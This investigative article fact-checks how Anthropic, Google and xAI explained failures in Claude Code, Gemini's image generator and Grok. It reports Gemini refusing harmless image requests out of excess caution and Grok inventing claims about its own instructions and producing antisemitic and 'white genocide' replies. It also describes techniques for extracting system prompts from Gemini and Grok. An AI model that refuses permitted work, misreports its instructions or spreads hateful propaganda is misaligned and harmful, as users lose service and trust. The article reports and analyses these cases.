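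Outsiders might still be able to check that bug in Claude Code's leaked source code. A packaging error exposed the code on 31 March, five days after the bug shipped, as *Thinking Depth Regression* recounts. The leaked copy should contain the faulty lines if they were in the part that runs on users' computers.

### Whether Anthropic announced the lower effort

Many users called the change to medium effort silent. In *Claude Code Defaults to Medium Effort Now*, Chaban (2026) describes noticing shallower plans and missed edge cases before discovering that Anthropic had "quietly" changed the setting. A user who replied to Cherny said they had lost about a day of work finding out.

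Anthropic told Max and Team subscribers in its release notes that Opus 4.6 now defaulted to medium effort and that they could change it, according to a copy captured on 4 March (NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*). Cherny and Anthropic's report both say that a dialog inside Claude Code also explained the decision. *Thinking Depth Regression* is therefore wrong to claim that Anthropic did not communicate the change to users, although the March notes name only two groups of customers and the lower default later applied to others.

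Anthropic said that most users kept the medium setting even after it made the setting more visible. Those users may have been satisfied, or they may have dismissed the notices without reading them. Anthropic also listed the return of "ultrathink", a keyword that asks for more thinking, among the improvements it made after users complained. But the release notes of 4 March show that ultrathink came back in the same release that announced the lower default.

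### When high effort returned

Anthropic also gave the wrong date, 7 April, for a more important change, its reversal of the lower default. According to its changelog, it restored high effort that day only for Team and Enterprise customers, people paying per request with an API key, and those using Claude through another company's cloud. The entry doesn't include the Pro and Max plans that individuals buy. This matches Cherny's announcement the day before, which proposed testing high effort only for Team and Enterprise users.

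Pro and Max subscribers waited about two more weeks for the higher default. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* copies a later set of notes, in which these subscribers' default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 "is now high (was medium)". Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists the same change. Anthropic might have switched these subscribers remotely on 7 April and documented it late, but the words "was medium" suggest otherwise. Those who moved to Opus 4.7 after its release on 16 April may have left the medium default sooner, since that model's default is higher.

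According to the same notes, the change for Pro and Max arrived in version 2.1.117, which contradicts Anthropic's statement that it had resolved all three issues by 20 April in version 2.1.116. The error is only a matter of weeks, but it hides that Anthropic restored the better setting for its business customers first.

### Why adaptive thinking is missing from the report

Hours after his first reply, Cherny found evidence that the lower default was not the whole problem in five transcripts from a user whose sessions were already set to high effort. In his second reply, he wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns". Claude had made up a software version number, part of a code identifier and a list of packages, all on turns where it had done no thinking, but had been right on turns with deep thinking. Cherny said that his team was investigating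 and suggested switching adaptive thinking off in the meantime.

The user who had sent the transcripts tried that workaround and soon reported more poor answers, while another user said it made a huge difference. Anthropic didn't mention adaptive thinking in the report it published two and a half weeks later.

Anthropic may have left adaptive thinking out of its report because the feature was working as designed. *Steering thinking*, part of Anthropic's documentation, explains that Claude judges each request and may answer without thinking. A wrong judgement is therefore a limitation of the model, while the report covers changes to the software around it. Timing may also explain the omission, since adaptive thinking arrived in February and the report's coverage starts in March.

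*Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the caching bug misled Cherny, since a session that keeps discarding its thinking could look like one that never had any. This is possible, because the bug was active when he read the transcripts. But the bug doesn't explain the February decline, and Anthropic hasn't published the results of the investigation that Cherny announced. Until it does, adaptive thinking remains the acknowledged change most likely to have contributed to that decline.

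Anthropic has since relied on the feature more heavily. According to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer turn thinking off or give that model a fixed thinking budget.

### Usage limits that ran out early

Users had also complained that they reached their usage limits too soon. Anthropic said it believed the caching bug caused this, because each request with missing thinking no longer matched the stored copy, so the servers had to process it again.

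Extra processing also had an earlier cause. *Thinking Depth Regression* summarises another user, Sean Swanson's, analysis of 119,866 requests. Cached copies lasted an hour throughout February, but from 8 March between 83% and 93% of new ones lasted five minutes. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the company had made this change on purpose on 6 March, and argued that it reduced costs overall. It could have the opposite effect for a subscriber who often paused for ten minutes.

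After Anthropic published its report, *Thinking Depth Regression* dropped the claim that the shorter lifetime was deliberate and accepted the bug as the explanation. This conceded too much, because a bug that shipped on 26 March can't explain a change that began on 6 March. Sumner had already acknowledged the 6 March change.

The report also conflicts with what Cherny told users on 12 or 13 April. He blamed the complaints about limits largely on cache misses in very long conversations, and said Anthropic had ruled out regressions in the harness. But the bug that Anthropic blamed ten days later was a regression in the harness, and the company had already released the fix when Cherny wrote.

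### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

Anthropic's report contains this sentence close to its description of a change that the company knew would make Claude Code slightly less intelligent by default. The two are consistent if "our models" means only the trained models and the servers that run them. Anthropic itself makes this distinction by treating effort as a product setting, a choice between speed and depth, and anyone who wanted the old behaviour could select high effort. On that reading, lowering the default to medium effort changed the product but did not degrade the model.

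But most readers wanted to know whether Anthropic had knowingly given them worse answers, and with the default setting, it had. The loss was small in Anthropic's own tests, and the company had an understandable reason. The sentence is still misleading as a reply to users who were complaining about Claude Code, not the underlying model.

Anthropic may also have needed to save computing power, but this is harder to establish. It told Axios that the changes to effort had nothing to do with limited computing capacity or with Mythos, a more powerful model it was developing (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). A week later, it told Fortune that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry", according to InfoQ (2026). All three changes in the report would normally reduce the amount of text that Claude has to process or write. This is equally consistent with trying to save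 capacity and trying to make a slow product faster. Internal messages about the 4 March decision could settle the question.

Anthropic's statement that direct use of its API was unaffected also needs outside evidence. In the Hacker News thread, one developer reported the same decline while using Claude through a different harness that had barely changed, and another noticed it in Microsoft's Copilot. Neither gave measurements. Identical tests run daily since January through both Claude Code and another harness would show whether the decline was confined to Claude Code.

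### Complaints and repairs after the report

The report didn't satisfy everyone. Fortune (2026) described users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's handling of their complaints. InfoQ quoted a user who objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results with an older version. Others said Claude Code was handing more work to Haiku, a cheaper model. The report doesn't address that claim.

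Anthropic promised to test every change to the system prompt more widely, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version of Claude Code. Outsiders can't observe most of this, but they can see the default effort level, which was high again when Anthropic (2026) added Opus 4.8 to Claude Code in May.

### Verdicts

| Anthropic's claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort fell to medium on 4 March | NewReleases captured the release notes that day | Confirmed |
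| Anthropic explained the lower default to users | The notes announced it, but only to Max and Team subscribers; other groups later had it too | Qualified |
| Ultrathink came back after users complained about the lower default | The notes show it in the same release that announced the default | Contradicted |
| Anthropic reversed the lower default on 7 April | The changelog leaves out Pro and Max subscribers, who got high effort about two weeks later | Contradicted |
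| Anthropic had resolved all three issues by version 2.1.116 | Pro and Max subscribers got high effort in version 2.1.117 | Contradicted |
| Hiding the thinking text changed only the display (Cherny, 6 April) | Vanik's estimates of thinking length are about the same before and after | Confirmed |
| A bug discarded earlier thinking from 26 March to 10 April | Vanik's last week of data fits but can't identify the cause, and the changelog doesn't list the fix | Untested |
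| Regressions in the harness did not cause the complaints about usage limits (Cherny, 12 or 13 April) | Anthropic later blamed a bug in the harness | Contradicted |
| The caching bug made usage limits run out early | Swanson's logs show a shorter cache lifetime almost three weeks before the bug | Qualified |
| The brevity instruction lowered performance by 3% | Only Anthropic has the test results | Untested |
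| Three changes explain the complaints | Vanik's logs show a decline from February, and the changelog lists other faults | Qualified |
| Direct use of the API was unaffected | Users of other harnesses complained too, but gave no measurements | Untested |
| "We never intentionally degrade our models" | True if it excludes product settings; Anthropic knowingly accepted lower intelligence at the default setting | Qualified |
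| The lower effort had nothing to do with limited computing capacity | No internal records of the decision are public | Untested |
| New checks will make similar failures much less likely | Outsiders can't see most of the checks | Untested |

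## Google's account of Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi era. Requests for Vikings, medieval British kings and America's Founding Fathers produced similar errors, and Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people. Anyone could see the fault in pictures all over social media, whereas it took an engineer's logs to show that Claude Code had changed. People argued about how much of Gemini's behaviour Google had intended.

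The feature was about three weeks old when Google's communications team wrote on X on 21 February that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next day, the company paused the generation of pictures of people and promised an improved version soon (Fortune, 2024). Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published a fuller explanation on 23 February.

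A picture alone is weak evidence that Gemini misbehaved, since the user may have asked for a Black German soldier. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts produced the pictures it described. But Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) gives the prompts for some of them, including one for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king". Google also accepted that the pictures were wrong, so the incident itself is not in doubt.

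### Google's two causes

Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to work well for users worldwide. He added that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see people of several ethnicities, but a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people from a particular culture or period, should get what they asked for.

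According to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and refused harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

He did not explain how the tuning worked. He wrote that "hallucinations are a known challenge" with language models, meaning that the models sometimes make things up. This is true, but it is a poor explanation for the historical pictures if, as outside evidence suggests, Google's own software had been adding ethnicities to users' requests, because the image model was then following the altered requests.

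### How the software could change a request

The Tom's Guide article *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that Gemini's chatbot took the user's request, added its own interpretation and passed the result to a separate image model, Imagen 2, which drew the pictures.

Suppose a user asks for "a 1943 German soldier". The software rewrites this as a fuller description and adds a term such as "South Asian", one of the examples Ars Technica gives. If the image model receives only the rewritten text, it cannot distinguish the user's words from the added ones, so it draws a South Asian man in a German uniform. The same step would produce a reasonable picture of "a mechanic". To avoid the absurd result, somebody has to write an exception for historical subjects, or the software has to recognise them on its own.

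### Evidence that Gemini rewrote requests

The best evidence predates the scandal. McKay reports in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that about two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI expert, posted a prompt on LinkedIn that got Gemini to reveal its instructions for images. Gostev observed that when Google modified a user's request, it explicitly added different ethnicities. He suggested that this overcompensated for bias in the training data.

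In early February there was no press coverage of the affair for Gemini to repeat, and no public row for Gostev to take sides in. Gemini may still have invented or garbled some of the text, as a model can with any extracted prompt. Ars Technica mentions a person on X who also claimed to have got Gemini to describe the system. If that person's text closely matched Gostev's, the evidence would be much stronger, but McKay's article only paraphrases what Gostev found. Gostev's post makes it likely that an instruction to add ethnicities existed by early February, but it can't show who wrote the instruction or whether it contained an exception for history that Gemini failed to apply.

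After the row began, users found other signs that text was being added to their requests. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes, records that one user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip company. Gemini refused, citing a policy on pictures of people, but offered a written description that would include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. The most likely explanation is that Gemini had received text about ethnicity and gender along with the request and treated it as the user's. Gemini is less likely to have made this up than if the user had asked about its instructions directly, but the evidence is still only a screenshot.

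Neither kind of evidence shows what text reached the image model. A user could test whether the software adds words to a request by ending it with "holding a sign that says". If the software adds its words at the end, the image model may paint them on the sign.

Mike Solana published the fullest description of the system, *Google's Culture of Fear*, in Pirate Wires, drawing on anonymous Google employees. According to Solana, Gemini sent each image request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become several descriptions, including a laughing Asian mechanic in overalls and a Black woman holding a wrench. The image model checked these descriptions against safety rules, drew the pictures and then checked the pictures too. Engineers had trained the rewriting model on examples written by a third language model, which followed a "preamble" on diversity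 several pages long. One person close to the work told Solana that staff spent "probably half of our engineering hours on this".

Solana's article is openly hostile to Google, and his sources were eager to complain about their employer, so readers have good reason to distrust its judgements. The "half" is also one person's guess. His description of the order of the software's steps is less open to slant, and it is detailed enough that a leaked document could prove it wrong. His account doesn't fit Gostev's perfectly, because if a separate model did the rewriting, the chatbot Gostev questioned might not have had the instructions for it. In both accounts, though, Google's software added ethnicities to what users had typed.

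### Whether "tuning" was an accurate word

In AI, "tuning" often means fine-tuning, which is extra training that changes the model itself, but people also use it loosely for adjusting settings or instructions. If Solana is right that engineers had fine-tuned the rewriting model, Raghavan's word was accurate in the strict sense. If Gemini was simply following a written instruction, as Gostev's extract suggests, Raghavan used the word loosely.

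In either version, someone at Google had written that pictures should include a range of ethnicities, and the software altered users' requests accordingly. Raghavan mentions neither fact. Two days before his post, Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, had blamed "over-aggressive RLHF", meaning that training on human ratings had gone too far. Nothing in Raghavan's post contradicted that explanation.

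"Tuning" was therefore vague but not false, and the vagueness suited Google, because a fault that a model acquired in training sounds more like an accident than an instruction with a missing exception does. Google's formal explanation didn't mention that Gemini rewrites prompts to show more diversity, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed the reasons for it in a podcast interview that Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* announced.

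OpenAI had been more open about a similar technique in July 2022, when it announced a change to its image generator DALL‑E. McKay quotes the announcement as saying that the technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, "like 'firefighter'". Ars Technica adds that it worked by inserting words such as "Black" or "female" into the prompt, hidden from the user. Users could still read the rule, and could have noticed that it would also apply to a prompt like "a 1943 German soldier", which doesn't specify a race.

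The technique was not unusual by 2024. Platformer had noticed ChatGPT adding gender and racial diversity to prompts for DALL‑E 3, and Ars Technica had found signs of something similar in Meta's image generator in December 2023. Adobe instead adjusted the people in its pictures to the region in the user's profile, unless the user specified an ethnicity. Google could have described its method without revealing much that competitors didn't already know.

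### What Google intended

Google deliberately designed Gemini to show a diverse range of people in its images, and never denied wanting this. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote during the row that "we design our image generation capabilities to reflect our global user base" and that Google would keep doing this for open-ended requests.

The global user base that Raghavan cited was probably only part of the reason Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarises a Wired history of Gemini, which found that early prototypes of its image generator had produced racial stereotypes. Wired spoke to more than 50 current and former Google employees, according to Quartz. Platformer also describes prompt rewriting as a way to make up for a lack of diversity in training data.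 Raghavan's post does not mention stereotypes, though Krawczyk had written that Google takes "representation and bias seriously".

Many critics went further and argued that Google intended the historical pictures too. Stratechery quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" and that a request for Vikings or NHL players was "the base case, not an edge case". If the instruction had no exception for history, Silver was right that the pictures followed from it. But people who write general rules often overlook cases where they give absurd results, and Google claimed to have made this mistake. Silver's two examples also differ, because Raghavan gives football players as a case where users may want a range of people. Google may well have intended a mixed ice hockey team, but it did not intend mixed Vikings.

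Solana's reporting provides some of the better evidence that Google did not intend to produce these images. Several employees told him that the Gemini team saw the pictures of Black and Asian Nazis as a problem because people of colour might find them offensive. The team may have reached this view only after the backlash, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to produce such pictures. Solana also describes teams that rarely worked together, and nobody he spoke to could name a person responsible. This looks more like a mistake than a policy of rewriting history.

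The same employees' accounts give less support to Google's explanation of the refusals. Solana reports that the team was much less troubled that Gemini left white people out. Platformer attributes the refusals to the rewriting of requests as well, but a rewritten request would normally produce a picture of the wrong people, not a refusal, so Google had reason to attribute the refusals to a separate cause. Some refusals may have been due to policy, since Fairchild's founders were real people and Raghavan lists depictions of real people among the things Google had tried to prevent. For the rest, nobody seems to have published repeated tests that would show Gemini becoming more cautious over its three weeks.

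Before Raghavan's post, Platformer judged that Gemini's refusal to depict white people was probably a bug. It based that judgment on the wording of Google's statement, so the judgment is not independent evidence for Google's account.

Critics also complained about Gemini's written answers. Stratechery reports that Gemini gave no clear answer on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality rules had caused more harm. Rewriting image requests can't account for a written answer like that. Training may have given Gemini a broader slant, but this would not conflict with Google's explanation, which covers only the image feature.

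### What Google knew before launch

Raghavan's statement that "this wasn't what we intended" does not rule out the possibility that Google knew Gemini would produce the historical pictures and launched it anyway. He doesn't describe any tests before the launch or say whether anyone had raised concerns. He promises "extensive testing" before the feature returns, which suggests that the earlier testing had fallen short.

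Solana reports that people warned the team about "overdiversification" before launch, and that the team understood its system was making even ordinary results worse. This is the most serious allegation in his article, but he doesn't say who gave the warning, when, or whether it mentioned historical figures. An engineer who complained that Gemini put too much variety into pictures of mechanics would not necessarily have foreseen the German soldiers. Solana also cites no document for the warning, although he had obtained screenshots of Google's advice to engineers against words such as "ninja".

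There were also public warnings, though most were general. According to the Associated Press, the researchers who developed Imagen wrote in 2022 that such systems raise concerns about "social and cultural exclusion and bias", and Google withheld a public demonstration partly for this reason. That warning was mainly about pictures that leave people out, so it helps explain why Google wanted to show a range of people but is weak evidence of whether the company foresaw the historical cases. OpenAI's experience was more relevant because its technique also produced some awkward pictures at first, according to Ars Technica. Gostev had published his finding while the feature was live, but there is no evidence that anyone at Google saw his post.

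Silver called the failure "incredibly predictable", while a post of 23 February reproduced by Tom's Guide said Google "couldn't anticipate" it. Silver is more convincing, because a tester needed only to ask for a Viking or a medieval king to see the problem. Either Google's testers did not try enough requests of this kind, or they did and the company launched anyway. Only internal test results and launch records could show which happened.

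Lack of time may be part of the explanation. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff "probably weren't given resources" to solve it in the time available. He was guessing from outside the company. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the Gemini app, told Wired that Google had wanted "quality over speed, but fast" when developing the chatbot, though Quartz's summary links this remark to the chatbot's early days as Bard.

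### The congressional inquiry and later statements

The House Judiciary Committee wrote to Google about Gemini in March 2024, but no internal document about the historical images seems to have come to public attention as a result. The committee's subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government later published its final report. According to the Washington Examiner's *Weaponization committee releases sprawling 17,000-page final report*, most of its 17,019 pages are transcripts of 99 closed-door interviews and depositions, some previously unreleased. Anyone looking for testimony about Gemini's launch would need to search those transcripts.

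The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, also asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 15 other firms for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes these requests as letters, which are easier to refuse than subpoenas. They would not cover an email in which a Google manager approved the diversity instruction, or dismissed a tester's warning, unless somebody had also sent it to the government. Alphabet could therefore answer Jordan in full and still leave the main questions about the launch open.

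Google's leaders added little about the cause in the weeks after Raghavan's post. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees on 27 February that the images were "completely unacceptable" and that staff were working "around the clock" on a fix, Fox Business reported in *Is the Gemini fallout a 'Bud Light moment' for Google?* Solana complained that Pichai had not described in any detail what had gone wrong. Former staff have spoken to Wired for its history of the period, and one who saw the test results could still reveal whether Google knew about the historical pictures before launch.

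### Verdicts

| Google's claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini produced inaccurate historical pictures | Ars Technica shows examples with their prompts | Confirmed |
| Google designed the feature to show a range of people | Gostev extracted an instruction to add ethnicities; Solana's sources describe a system built to do so | Confirmed |
| It wanted a range because its users come from all over the world | Android Authority relays Wired's finding that early prototypes produced stereotypes, a further reason that Raghavan left out | Qualified |
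| The historical pictures came from "tuning" that failed to account for exceptions | The evidence fits, but Raghavan left out that software rewrote users' requests | Qualified |
| Gemini refused some harmless requests | Stratechery and many users met such refusals | Confirmed |
| The refusals came from a model that had grown too cautious over time | Nobody seems to have published repeated tests from those three weeks | Untested |
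| Google did not want inaccurate historical pictures | Solana's sources say that staff saw them as a problem, but also that the team had a warning about "overdiversification" | Qualified |
| Google did not want Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group | No internal records of the decision are public | Untested |
| Google would test the feature extensively before restoring it | Outsiders can't see the tests | Untested |

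## xAI's accounts of Grok's political outbursts

Elon Musk's AI company xAI had at least six failures to explain between February 2025 and January 2026, all involving its chatbot Grok, whereas Google had one. Readers can therefore check whether xAI repeated its explanations, and whether the fixes it promised after one failure were working when the next occurred.

xAI runs Grok in several places. On X, the social network that Musk also controls, anyone can tag the @grok account in a post and get a public reply. People can also talk to Grok in a chat window or use a separate app. A repair to one of these can leave the others unchanged.

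### February 2025: an employee who didn't ask

In February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt, which xAI then left open to them, noticed a line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports the explanation xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin gave on X. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He also said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

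The users' discovery confirms that the instruction existed, but not who wrote it. The instruction favoured Musk, but an employee who wanted to please him, or who thought Grok's answers about him were unfair, could have written it without his knowledge.

Babuschkin also said that "the system is working as it should", because open prompts had let users catch the line. Users did catch it, but by his own account, one employee could change Grok's live instructions without approval. The posts that Nolan quotes contain no promise of measures to prevent a repeat.

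### May 2025: "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering X users' unrelated questions with talk of "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a campaign of extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, that many were deleted, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

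xAI then posted that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in breach of the company's policies. It had bypassed xAI's existing code review, Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports.

The behaviour fits a changed system prompt very well, since it started suddenly, appeared under unrelated questions and ended the same day. Retraining would be unlikely to make a model raise one subject everywhere, whereas a system prompt accompanies every question. An outside researcher pointed to the prompt in 404 Media's article before xAI explained anything, so this part of the account doesn't rest on the company's word. CNBC also replicated the replies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about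 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, so they were not just doctored screenshots.

Grok's own statements about its prompt are much less useful. The Princeton professor Zeynep Tufekci got it to recite a supposedly "verbatim" prompt, which included an instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide'". Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* notes that Grok was citing users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, so it may have been repeating what they said. The recited text also doesn't quite match Grok's behaviour. In a reply quoted by Platformer, Grok called the claim "highly debated", which is not how a model would normally describe something it had accepted as real. Grok may have followed the instruction only partly, or the recited wording may be wrong.

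Grok also described itself to users as "instructed by my creators at xAI" (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*). Grok had no information about who wrote the line or whether a manager had approved it, so this description is not reliable evidence against xAI's claim that nobody had authorised the change, even though it would contradict that claim if taken literally.

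xAI did not name the person responsible, and Engadget noted that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Futurism argued that Musk was exactly the kind of person who would do something like this. That is an inference from motive, and other people at xAI could have shared the motive or wanted to embarrass him. The record of who submitted the change, or sworn testimony from that person or a reviewer, would be real evidence.

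In May, as in February, xAI blamed an employee acting without approval. The repetition shows that xAI had not fixed the weakness Babuschkin described three months earlier. It doesn't make the May account less likely to be true, because a company with weak controls should expect more than one unauthorised change.

Grok also questioned the accepted figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) later described this alongside the South African replies and said that xAI blamed the incident on the unauthorised change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), however, reported that xAI had not clarified whether the Holocaust and South African replies were connected. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously affect an answer about the Holocaust, unless it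 also encouraged Grok to distrust official figures. In a retest on 21 May, Grok gave mainstream answers.

xAI may not have fully reversed the South African instruction at first. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, some users could apparently still trigger Grok's outbursts with a joke phrase after xAI announced the reversal.

### What xAI promised in May

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. IT-Online quotes it as saying that the public could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok". It would also add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. Finally, it would monitor Grok round the clock, so as to respond faster when automated systems missed a problem, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

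Publishing the prompts let outsiders read them without coaxing the text out of Grok, and see when each change was made. xAI's GitHub page lists prompts for both the chat assistant and the bot on X. The July outburst, seven weeks after xAI promised to publish the prompts, tested how complete that collection was.

### July 2025: "MechaHitler"

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that xAI was dealing with it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI apologised late on 11 July and gave a much more detailed explanation through Grok's X account.

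xAI said that an update to an "upstream code path" had brought back a set of old instructions by mistake. Its engineers then ran ablations, meaning that they removed or changed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply. The third asked for engaging, humanlike replies that didn't repeat what the original post contained.

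These lines could cause trouble together. Suppose one user posts something hateful and another tags Grok in a reply, so that the bot receives the thread along with its instructions. If it reflects the tone, it writes something hateful too, and if it also avoids repeating the post, it has to add new material. xAI said that Grok had reinforced hate speech already present in a thread in this way.

The explanation is therefore plausible, but xAI gave no results from its ablations. An outsider could give Grok the same hateful threads many times, with and without the three lines. That would show whether the lines are enough to cause such replies, but not whether xAI was using them on 8 July.

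Musk's shorter explanation is partly consistent with this, since a model that mirrors its users is in a sense too compliant. But he blamed how Grok responded to users and didn't mention that xAI had instructed it to respond that way. According to Engadget, Grok also made some of the Nazi references unprompted.

### Dates that don't fit the July account

| Date in July 2025 (Pacific time) | What happened |
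|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Sunday 6 | Reporters describe antisemitic replies about Hollywood; at 4:01 p.m. xAI changes the published prompt |
| Monday 7, about 11 p.m. | The update that xAI later blames goes live |
| Tuesday 8 | xAI removes the published "politically incorrect" instruction and, after about 16 hours, disables the bot |
| Friday 11 | xAI gives Grok new instructions and apologises |
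| Tuesday 15 | xAI restores a prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers |

Grok was already repeating antisemitic ideas before the update that xAI blamed. *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) appeared on 6 July, before that update. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes a user asking whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes in films. Grok answered with a familiar conspiracy theory about Jewish executives. In June, according to eWeek, it had instead called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic.

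Those replies were milder than praise for Hitler, and xAI may well be right about why Grok became so much worse on 8 July. But its explanation can't explain why Grok had begun to change by the 6th. The cause may be whatever Musk had announced on the 4th, or the change to the published prompt on the 6th, if some of the replies came after it.

The new prompt told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, in The Verge, dates the change to 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, about 31 hours before the update that xAI blamed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, cites a programmer, Lucas Hansen, who dated it to Monday. The two accounts may describe different changes, since eWeek reports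 several between Sunday and Tuesday.

Many readers took the "politically incorrect" instruction to be the cause. NPR reports that xAI removed it on the day of the outburst, but the company didn't include it among the three lines it blamed. xAI's ablation tests may have shown that the instruction was harmless, which would explain why the company restored a prompt containing this permission a week later. Or xAI may have left it out because it would have been awkward to blame a line it had deliberately added two days before the outburst. Only the ablation results could show which explanation is right.

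### Whether the May promises held in July

The line about offending people who are politically correct does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. Willison points this out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* and judges xAI's practice of publishing prompts by hand "clearly not adequate". xAI had promised that the public could review every change to Grok's prompt, but by its own account a change to Grok's instructions went live without appearing in that history. This is true even if, as the company might argue, the line came from old code and was not a new prompt.

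In the same post, Willison relayed a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, the version on a $300-a-month plan, refused to reveal its system prompt. He later added that a display fault might be the cause, so the report is weak evidence that xAI was hiding anything.

xAI's monitoring of Grok did not work very well. The bot went wrong at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI says its staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so they left it running for roughly three more hours or longer.

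The promised review of prompt changes is harder to judge. xAI didn't say anyone had bypassed it in July. A reviewer may have approved the update without realising that it would bring back old instructions, or the review may not have covered that part of the code.

### Running old prompts against the same questions

The published prompts also let the New York Times test how xAI's changes affected Grok's politics. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used Grok's developer API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times and compared the answers.

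By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

The change was clear on some individual questions. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 6 July, it said that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents". On 8 July it said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it said there were only two. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* notes that an update immediately after the antisemitic outburst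 was an exception to the rightward trend, which may explain the answer of 8 July.

Asking the same questions under different prompts is a good way to measure a prompt's effect. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions, and found it much more neutral. Both results support xAI's general claim that a few lines of prompt can change how Grok behaves. However, the reporters could only test the prompts they had, and the July statement shows that the public collection was missing at least one important line. Testing through the API also leaves out the surrounding thread of posts that the bot receives on X.

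*Don't Change My View* (2025) compared Grok 4's published prompt with a version the researchers had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The researchers concluded that their method of detecting ideological bias also works on long commercial prompts. Outsiders could use such a method to watch for slants that a company hasn't announced, though this experiment did not test an edit made by xAI.

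The Times's analysis is better evidence of Musk's influence than guesses about motive. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. This makes it likely that Musk directed at least some changes to Grok, but it does not show that he ordered the ones in February or May, which xAI says nobody had authorised. A third of the answers moved left, which also suggests that xAI could not steer Grok precisely even when it tried.

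### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

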